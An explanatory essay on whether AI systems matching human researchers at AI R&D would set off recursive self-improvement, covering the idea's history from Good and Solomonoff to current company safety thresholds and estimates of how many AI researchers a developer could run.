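# Human-level AI research ability as the trigger for recursive self-improvement

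## The claim and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. A mild form is already under way, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them. Many researchers expect a much stronger form, usually called an intelligence explosion, in which the process speeds itself up until advances that would have taken years take months or less.

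Many people think the decisive moment will come when AI systems match human researchers at AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. The pace depends on a few thousand skilled people and the computers they use until AI systems can do the work too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, judged from preliminary evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible and urged governments to prepare. In the same month, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback from AI into its own development was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be strengthening. Both groups allow that AI could match human researchers without an explosion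 following.

### From research idea to finished model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are set by training rather than by hand. During training, the network works through enormous amounts of text, code and practice problems, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers after each batch to make the next answers slightly better. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and it ties up a great many chips. No company can try every idea at that scale, so most research happens beforehand, on smaller models.

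Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would produce a better model. The team trains two small models, one on the new mix and one on the old, and compares them. If the new mix does better, the team repeats the test at a few larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Changes that still help at those sizes go into the next large training run. The company then trains the resulting model further on particular skills, tests it, and has its own staff start using it, partly to work on its successor. The computing power used for the trials is called experimental compute, and the computing power used to run finished models, whether for customers or for research, is called inference compute.

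A new model can outperform the last one because its developers had more or better chips (hardware progress) or because they used their chips better (software progress). Software progress includes better algorithms and data, cleaner code, more efficient ways to run a trained model, better-organised research and, occasionally, a whole new approach. One common measure of it is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple version, which tracks how long it takes to train a model to predict text as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-2 did in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. They warn that a fuller account would also look at what the models can do and whether the gains depend on scale.

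Chan and colleagues give two reasons why the debate centres on software. AI systems are improving quickly at the kind of work that produces software advances. Those advances can also be used in further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and data centres. The scenario that gets the most attention is therefore a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven progress in software alone compresses years of advances into months or less while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

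### The argument, link by link

Put as a chain, the claim runs like this:

1. AI systems come to do AI R&D as well as human researchers do, unaided and at no greater cost.
2. Developers can run as many copies of such a system as their chips allow, so the amount of research labour multiplies.
3. The larger workforce finds improvements faster than people did, and better AI systems follow.
4. Better systems amount to a larger and abler workforce, so the next round of improvement goes faster than the last.

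People disagree about what "as well as human researchers" should mean. The definition affects when AI would meet that standard, but not the structure of the argument.

Matching, copying and finding improvements would together give a jump in the pace of progress, well short of an explosion. If a company's research labour grew a hundredfold overnight and then stayed at that level, the pace of progress would jump and then hold steady or fall. What Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration also requires the last link, in which better systems make the next round faster. Progress then keeps speeding up even though human labour, compute and other outside inputs do not grow.

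Feedback loops are common in technology. Better chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers design better chips, but the engineers themselves don't get faster, and nobody expects that loop to run away. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may be different because, as AI systems take over more research tasks from people, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produced it.

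### Good's machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, coined the term "intelligence explosion" and changed his mind about the point at which it would start. In a 1959 report, which Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes, he expected the explosion once a machine was "good enough" for people to put it to work on designing a better one. He based this threshold on whether the machine could do the design work, without comparing it to human ability.

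Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the cost, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage, the "baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen around 1978. He defined an "explosive" development as one far faster than any previous development in science. An associate editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial mind would need a very long time to make progress, a doubt some people still share.

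In 1965 Good set an even higher threshold, defining an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010), and his version shows why Good required a machine more intelligent than people, not just equally intelligent. Chalmers argues that such a machine will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for each successor. The argument no longer works if the machine is only as intelligent as its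 makers, because it can then do only what they did. J. S. Hall made much the same point about self-improving programs. If people can build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another equal, but it does not logically follow that either could go on improving without limit.

Good's argument relied on machines that surpass humans. An argument that starts from machines that only match humans needs another reason to expect recursive self-improvement, and the obvious ones are that many copies could run at once and that each could work faster than a person.

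### Solomonoff's ten thousand machines

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff introduced numbers to the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which listed milestones in the development of AI. One, which he called a critical point, was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. A later one was a machine with roughly a human's problem-solving capacity in the fields it was designed for, and Solomonoff wanted computer science to be among the first of those fields. The next was a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and the last was one with many times that capacity. He thought that computer science depended on at most several thousand creative people for its progress, and that ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine could be built in about ten years.

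Solomonoff then wrote down what would happen next. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Let *R* be yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that *R* = 1 buys a second community's worth of them in a year at the starting price. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

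The first equation turns money into researchers. The second makes the growth rate of computing power per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. In 1985 the cost of computing halved about every four years, which gives *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. When the machines equal the human community in number, the total has doubled, and the halving time drops from four years to two. Combining the two equations gives

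d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because *c* is squared, the community grows faster than any exponential and becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes 4.6 years with *R* = 1, about 11 years with *R* = 0.1, and about 21.5 years with *R* = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes it take less than five times as long.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before reaching it, and instead estimated a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. He started from the date when ten thousand brain-sized machines would cost 100 million dollars, which he put forty years away, in about 2025.

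Each machine in Solomonoff's model only has to match a human researcher. The machines' intelligence stays the same, but they become cheaper, so there are more of them. The model is a precursor of today's argument, with two large differences. Its feedback loop depends on hardware getting cheaper, which is the slow route. Solomonoff also assumed that doubling the number of researchers would always double the rate of progress, however much they had already discovered.

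Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known writer on the subject, made a similar argument from speed in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. It assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' working time. Two years after AI systems reach "human equivalence", their speed doubles. They then do two years of work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends. Others kept Good's higher threshold. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological singularity*, expected the break to come when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress.

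### Seed AI and the chain reaction

Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps with coining it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "seed AI", a single program rather than a workforce, which its makers design to improve itself and which rewrites its own workings until it is superintelligent. He wrote that a cautious forecaster should assume self-enhancement takes off only near human-equivalent intelligence, and then over months or years, but that someone building safeguards should assume a self-modifying system without general intelligence starts the process and it finishes within weeks or hours.

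In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either "flatline, or FOOM", in the words of a later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* ("foom" is slang for a sudden runaway). Steady progress at a human pace seemed to him the least likely outcome. *Cascades cycles insight* compares the process to the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's crew drew a control rod out of the pile a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. Then they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, and Fermi predicted that the radiation trace would "climb and continue to climb". The rod had moved no further than in earlier pulls, but each fission now caused, on average, at least one more.

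The comparison to a nuclear pile gives good reason to expect a threshold, but little reason to expect it at human level. A pile goes critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. For AI, the corresponding point depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, and it could come below human ability or well above it. Yudkowsky himself expected the threshold at around the time AI systems became able to do AI theory.

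Two years later, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) described the trigger in roughly its modern wording. They wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the first AI "with humanlike AI research abilities" might reach superintelligence rapidly. They expected software to be the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies. They also noted that diminishing returns would work against rapid improvement, because researchers make the easiest improvements first.

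### From general intelligence to one occupation

Chalmers analysed the argument more carefully that same year. He used AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one above the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Human level is only an intermediate stage in this argument, because people could get from AI to AI+ themselves by extending whatever method produced the first human-level machine. The runaway improvement happens in the last step and depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledged that the thesis might be false. A 10% gain might yield a 5% gain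 in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, and if gains kept halving, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

He also weakened the trigger condition in two ways. He noted that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level", since a much weaker system would be enough if it could design better successors, although he knew of no clear example. He added that the argument doesn't require general intelligence, only a capacity that makes a system better at building systems with more of that same capacity. His example was programming ability. If programming is such a capacity, when the loop starts doesn't depend on unrelated skills such as poetry or diplomacy.

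Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shifted attention from what a machine can do to how much of the work of improving it the machine does itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which a system's own actions drive its further improvement more than people's work on it does. Crossover could come before or after a machine matches a human researcher. It would come after if a machine equaled a good researcher but only a few expensive copies existed, so that people still did most of the work. It would come before if a great many weaker systems did most of the work before any one of them could replace a top scientist.

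Current versions of the claim focus on a single occupation. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best humans at AI research within a couple of months, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030 or sooner (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This reverses Good's order, in which the machine first surpassed everyone at everything, and skill at designing machines came with that.

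The lower bar makes the trigger nearer and easier to test, but more then depends on the later steps in the chain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that recent models that begin with AI as good as a human researcher mostly track how efficiently that AI runs. The supply of labour is what grows in these models, so they describe a labour explosion. It is a separate question whether ten million competent researchers can do what Good's one ultraintelligent machine could do.

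### The rival view

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, which Dai and Crowley describe in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate gradually, according to the wiki article *Recursive self improvement*, and Paul Christiano revived and extended this view in 2018. Later objections have targeted particular steps in the argument. Salvaggio disputes the premise that AI will match human researchers, because AI has improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much of research isn't like that. Other critics accept the premise but doubt that multiplying research labour would multiply progress, because researchers also need compute for their experiments and a few tasks that resist automation could hold up the rest. The step from better AI to a faster next round faces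 two objections: the longstanding worry that ideas get harder to find, and the fact that a long training run takes months however capable its designers are. Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's word "unquestionably", arguing that if returns diminish fast enough, progress would slow down even with AI doing all of the research.

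## What counts as human-level ability in AI research

An AI system could match human researchers at one part of their work years before it matched them at the rest, and it could equal an ordinary researcher long before it equalled the best one. It could also do the whole job, but at a price no company would pay. Published definitions of human-level research ability treat these cases differently, so one system can meet some definitions and fail others. The choice of definition also affects the rest of the argument, since a company can only multiply its workforce with AI researchers it can afford to run.

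### From writing code to leading a programme

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, makes a first attempt at listing the tasks that make up the work of a leading AI company. It lists more than sixty, in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

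The work gets harder as whoever does it makes more of the decisions. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses AI in its own research, describes this progression in an engineer's career. A newcomer gets a task that someone else has spelled out, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on.

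The easiest threshold for AI to reach is writing research code. A researcher decides what an experiment needs, and the AI system writes and debugs the program. The best-known milestone for this is the "superhuman coder" from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes it as a system that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, only faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Under AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute budget to run thirty times as many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to work in every researcher's specialism, but they don't have to come up with ideas or choose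 between them.

These conditions go far beyond matching people. A company with 1,000 research engineers and a compute budget of $10 billion a year would have to run 30,000 agents for $500 million a year, or about $17,000 each. Each agent would work thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer, so a year's worth of that engineer's coding would cost about $560. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the same group, uses a simpler milestone, the Automated Coder, which it summarises as full automation of coding.

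Besides writing code, running a specified experiment involves launching the training runs, noticing when one goes wrong, getting it going again, and working out from the results whether the idea helped. A person still chooses the idea and decides what would count as success. OpenAI's "research intern" is roughly at this level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that does clearly specified research work at a person's direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built one. The definition uses a skilled researcher, not the best, as its standard and sets no condition on price or speed.

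Choosing which experiment to run is harder. Compute is limited, so a poor choice wastes compute as well as time. Researchers call this skill research taste. Anthropic says it includes picking important problems, knowing which results to believe and recognising when to give up on an approach. Whether the standard is an average researcher or a top one matters a great deal here. Anthropic allows that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data, in which case AI could match an average researcher and then stay at that level for years. Speed matters less, because choosing an experiment quickly doesn't shorten the experiment.

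Leading a research programme means making choices like these for months, while several projects compete for the same people and chips. Epoch AI gives the example of coordinating five projects, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. The natural comparison is with a company's senior researchers, who hold those jobs because their employers think their judgement is better than average. OpenAI's next target falls short of this, because the "automated AI researcher" it hopes to have by March 2028 would work under human supervision.

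### Definitions that cover the whole job

Replacing a developer's entire research staff is the hardest standard to meet, and even here definitions vary. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for systems that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. "Remote" limits this to work that a person could do from a computer, which excludes physical tasks such as installing chips. A system qualifies only when it can replace the worker who is hardest to replace, so in effect it must match the best researcher in each specialism.

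The definition of ASARA doesn't include price, though Eth and Davidson argue separately that soon after ASARA arrives, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Cunningham and colleagues include price in their definition of R&D automatability, which requires AI to match human researchers at equal cost. They judge the system by its results, so it can work quite differently from a person. This avoids a problem with checking off human tasks one by one. Epoch AI points out that human researchers write memos to share their findings, and AI systems may have other ways to do that. AI research might even come to progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of today's tasks would then miss the important developments.

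Anthropic's safety plans require it to decide when its models have reached this level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI R&D that the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. On a literal reading, this compares the models with the staff as a group. A model somewhat worse than the company's best scientist might therefore qualify if extra copies made up for the difference within the budget, though it would not meet Eth and Davidson's definition.

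Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* instead defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The definition includes no comparison with human researchers, and no limit on cost because the document assumes enough compute. A slow, expensive system that built a slightly better successor would meet this standard, but a company where AI did 99% of the research and people only chose the direction would not, however fast the company moved.

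A successor can also be better without being better at research. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of work on self-improving AI, write one round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

Here *k* counts the rounds, *X* is the part of the system that changes, and *Φ* is feedback on how well it is doing. *I* is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and decides which to apply. If *I* stays the same, *X* can get better at, say, answering medical questions without any change in the ability to produce the next improvement. Liu and colleagues call improvement recursive only when it extends to *I*. An AI system that built a successor that communicated better with patients but had the same research skills would satisfy Anthropic's wording without strengthening the feedback loop.

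The AI Futures Project's forecasts include a milestone beyond the AI coder, the superhuman AI researcher, which differs from the coder mainly in research taste. METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do, compares this approach with its own in the research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). According to METR, the AI Futures Model has a second phase in which the AI researcher's superhuman taste adds to the speed-up from automated coding. METR's simpler model doesn't separate coding from taste, so it can forecast when AI might reach one of these milestones, but not how quickly AI would improve afterwards. METR says that later progress could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

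### The same ability at a hundred times the price

Suppose an AI system can do everything any researcher at a company does, unaided and just as well, but needs $100 million of inference compute to do the work a human researcher does in a year for $1 million. Whether the system counts as human-level depends on the definition.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ASARA | Yes | It can substitute for any remote researcher, and price isn't a condition |
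| Able to build its own successor | Yes, with enough compute | It can do all the work without people |
| R&D automatability | No | It would have to cost no more than a human researcher |
| Able to replace the whole research staff at competitive cost | No | The limit is five times the human cost |
| Superhuman coder | No | The company could not afford thirty times as many agents as it has engineers |

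This system would hardly affect the pace of research, because a company that spent a billion dollars on it would get the equivalent of only ten more researchers. If its price then fell tenfold each year while its abilities stayed the same, it would come within Anthropic's factor of five after about sixteen months and cost the same as a person after two years. It would have met the ASARA definition two years before it met Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

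The cost condition is essential to arguments that rely on huge numbers of copies. Without it, a system can meet the definition before the trigger has been reached. But equal cost is a poor test for a system that makes only a few important decisions. A company might pay a hundred times a researcher's salary for advice from a system that was better than any human at choosing which large training run to do, because the wrong run could cost far more.

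### Ability, automation and acceleration

The definitions so far concern ability, or what AI systems could do. Automation is how much of the work companies hand over to them, and acceleration is how much faster AI improves as a result. METR attributes much of the confusion about recursive self-improvement to people using the term for different things. Some apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, some only to feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to fully autonomous growth.

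AI may be able to replace researchers well before or after it automates much of their work. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company might keep employing human researchers after AI could replace them, because of regulation or because new ways of working spread slowly. AI can also automate much of the work before it can replace anyone completely. Epoch AI rates each of its tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the work while a person directs it closely and puts the pieces together. If every task rated a 3, AI would be doing much of a company's research, but the company would still need its researchers.

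The second way to meet Anthropic's threshold requires the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without such contributions. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so faster progress from hiring or buying chips would not count. The trend must also look likely to bring further acceleration.

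Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In the policy's example, a company in a normal year trains with three times as much compute and uses it three times as efficiently, which has the same effect as a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years would give 9 × 9, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold increase in one year. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't always double the rate of progress. Because the threshold uses the word "expect", the company could say in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

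The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. For self-improvement, the Critical level includes both the ability of a "superhuman research-scientist" and a pace of progress. According to the May 2026 critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, that pace is five times the usual speed from one generation of models to the next, sustained for several months. Progress could double in speed and trigger Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so its thresholds may change.

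Self-sustaining acceleration has no minimum speed. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold one year, 2.6-fold the next and 2.7-fold the year after, with the same staff and chips, that would qualify, even though progress would be nowhere near twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for a much more extreme case, in which AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time, as the number of researchers does in Solomonoff's equations.

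A threshold based on pace is easier to connect to consequences, because people are worried about faster progress. But a company that waits to observe the speed-up will detect it only once it is under way. A threshold based on ability could give earlier warning if the company can test for the ability and the ability does lead to acceleration. Either threshold could be reached first. AI might double the pace of progress while people still made all the important choices. It might also become able to replace every researcher without doubling the pace, if the company had too few chips to run the extra experiments.

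### Why AI would meet the definitions at different times

AI systems are already much better than people at some research tasks and worse at others. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. By April 2026, its best model averaged a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold one. But Anthropic also reports that large gaps remain when the model has to choose the goal.

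Writing fast code gives quicker and more reliable feedback than choosing a research problem. A computer can time a program and check its output almost at once, so a model can try one version after another and keep whatever works. Developers can also train models on huge numbers of such problems, because each attempt gets a reliable score. When a team chooses a research problem, the results may take months to arrive, and they depend partly on luck and on how well other people carry out the work. Nobody finds out what would have happened if the team had chosen something else. A model therefore gets much less practice at choosing problems and learns less from each attempt.

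The gap shows up in forecasts too. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicts that AI's 50% time horizon will reach years or even decades on some software tasks by the end of 2026. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI has a 50% chance of completing. The prediction covers fairly difficult tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. The post gives a probability of just under 30% for full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028. On these estimates, AI could do decades' worth of some kinds of programming at least two years before it could do the whole job of an AI researcher.

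How much this matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Some argue that choosing the right problem matters most, so an AI system without research taste is a capable assistant that cannot drive progress by itself. Anthropic replies that big new ideas, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), come years apart. It says most progress in between is incremental, as developers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that AI is now very good at this work. That is a good reason to think AI could speed research up considerably before it had much taste, but it doesn't show that AI could then do without people. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the missing judgement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might improve rapidly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind that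 better algorithms require. The kinds it still did badly would then slow the feedback loop.

Uneven ability also makes some thresholds hard to apply. A model that speeds up training code thirteen times as much as a skilled person can in most of a working day is superhuman at one research task, but few people would call it a superhuman research scientist. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI gives no criterion for telling the two apart, and its system card for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. Without a criterion, the company could declare the threshold met or unmet on the same evidence.

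## How one matched researcher becomes a large workforce

Once a company has trained an AI system that matches a human researcher, it needs only available chips to run another copy. Training the system is expensive, but the company does it once, and every copy has the same training. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a person, and usually several more before that person does good research. Good researchers are so scarce that AI companies offer the best of them tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

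A copy doesn't need rest, either. People work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so one copy working at human speed all week puts in the hours of about four people. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the company's heaviest users were getting more than 60 hours of agent work done in a day by running several agents at once.

Copies can also think faster than people. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at fifty times human thinking speed. Together the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people, and their speed would help with work that has to be done in sequence.

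When one person learns something, each colleague still has to learn it separately. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* points out that millions of AI workers could build up knowledge much faster than people do if they learned on the job and shared the results. A company could give every copy the same notes, or train the next version on records of the copies' work.

Before AI can do the whole job, it mainly saves researchers' time. If better tools double the output of a company's 1,000 researchers, the company has the equivalent of 2,000, and to get more it must improve the tools again or hire. Once AI can do the whole job, the number of researchers depends on how many chips the company has and how much compute each AI researcher uses. AI researchers can work on reducing that compute. If they halve it, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Tadepalli (2026) compares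 such savings to population growth in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Chan and colleagues argue that, with research fully automated, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the workforce would be at the start. They count in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word:

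10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The first number is roughly what OpenAI alone could generate with all its inference compute. The second comes from a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat that as a day's work for one researcher. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate already accounts for models running around the clock, because it divides the chips' output over 24 hours by a person's output in eight.

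The method comes from Epoch AI, whose own estimate in October 2025 was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. OpenAI's chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion a day, and the number of messages ChatGPT sends implied about 20 trillion a day.

Estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work was much harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in a working day and would give OpenAI 80 million workers. But GPT-5, the model Epoch AI used for its estimate, needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, which would give OpenAI 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Other researchers have divided a company's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain. For OpenAI, this gives only about 100,000 workers, still ten times the roughly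 10,000 people Epoch AI thought the leading AI companies employed in total.

### What each AI researcher would cost to run

Chan and colleagues assume that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The first such system could easily cost more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on difficult tests "has only been possible by using more costly models". A developer trying to match human researchers for the first time would probably use its largest model and let it think for a long time.

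The price would then fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of five to ten a year, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a factor of 13. Part of the fall comes from better chips, which don't help a company limited to the chips it already has. Tadepalli uses an estimate that excludes hardware improvements, in which the compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If the first expert-level system needed a hundred times as much compute as Chan and colleagues assume, software progress at that rate would take about four years to close the gap. Automated researchers might shorten that time, but there would be few of them at first.

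### Whether tokens measure research

The half-million figure measures how much the models wrote, not whether they achieved what a researcher would have in a day. It also averages very uneven amounts. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) describes research in which the cost of running the same agent on the same task varied by a factor of up to 30.

OpenAI's own usage suggests that half a million tokens is too few to equal a researcher's daily work. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, $600 buys 60 million tokens, or the daily work of 120 researchers by Chan and colleagues' conversion. OpenAI says only that the tools are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, a much weaker claim than that each researcher has 120 assistants of equal ability.

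Part of the gap comes from accounting, since the bill includes text that agents read as well as text they write, and newer models have different prices. The agents also still depend on people. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what they wrote.

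OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, which by mid-August was 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. This measure is closer to a headcount, but an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the total.

### How much compute a company could spare

The 10¹³ tokens are everything OpenAI could generate, and most of that capacity serves its customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and R&D. If the company used all of the R&D half to run AI researchers, it would have no compute left to test their ideas or train the next model.

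A company that moves compute from customers to research loses sales. Anthropic's inference compute cost about $2.7 billion in 2025, and its revenue was about $4.5 billion, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, so each dollar's worth of compute moved to research would have cost it about $1.70 in sales. A company that expected its AI researchers to put it far ahead of its rivals might well accept that loss. It could also start by moving a small share of its compute. The 6% of total compute in AI 2027's forecast would be about 12% of OpenAI's inference compute, enough to run 2.4 million AI researchers by Chan and colleagues' figures.

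The supply of compute is also growing quickly. The total computing power of OpenAI's chips roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in one year, while raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. These totals are worldwide, the agents can't yet replace researchers, and companies will want them for many other jobs.

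Errors in the inputs multiply. The table starts with Chan and colleagues' central estimate and makes the assumptions less favourable one after another.

| Assumption, added to those above it | AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 20 million |
| A day's research takes ten times as many tokens | 2 million |
| Only a tenth of inference compute is available for research | 200,000 |
| Each token takes ten times as much compute | 20,000 |
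| Each token takes a hundred times as much compute, not ten | 2,000 |

Even if the estimate is ten times too high on all three counts, a company would still have several times as many AI researchers as human ones. A group of 2,000 AI researchers would be a useful addition to the staff but would not replace it. At the rate of software progress Tadepalli estimates, though, the 2,000 would become 20,000 in about two years on the same chips.

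Tadepalli expresses the limit as a formula:

*X* = *νZ*

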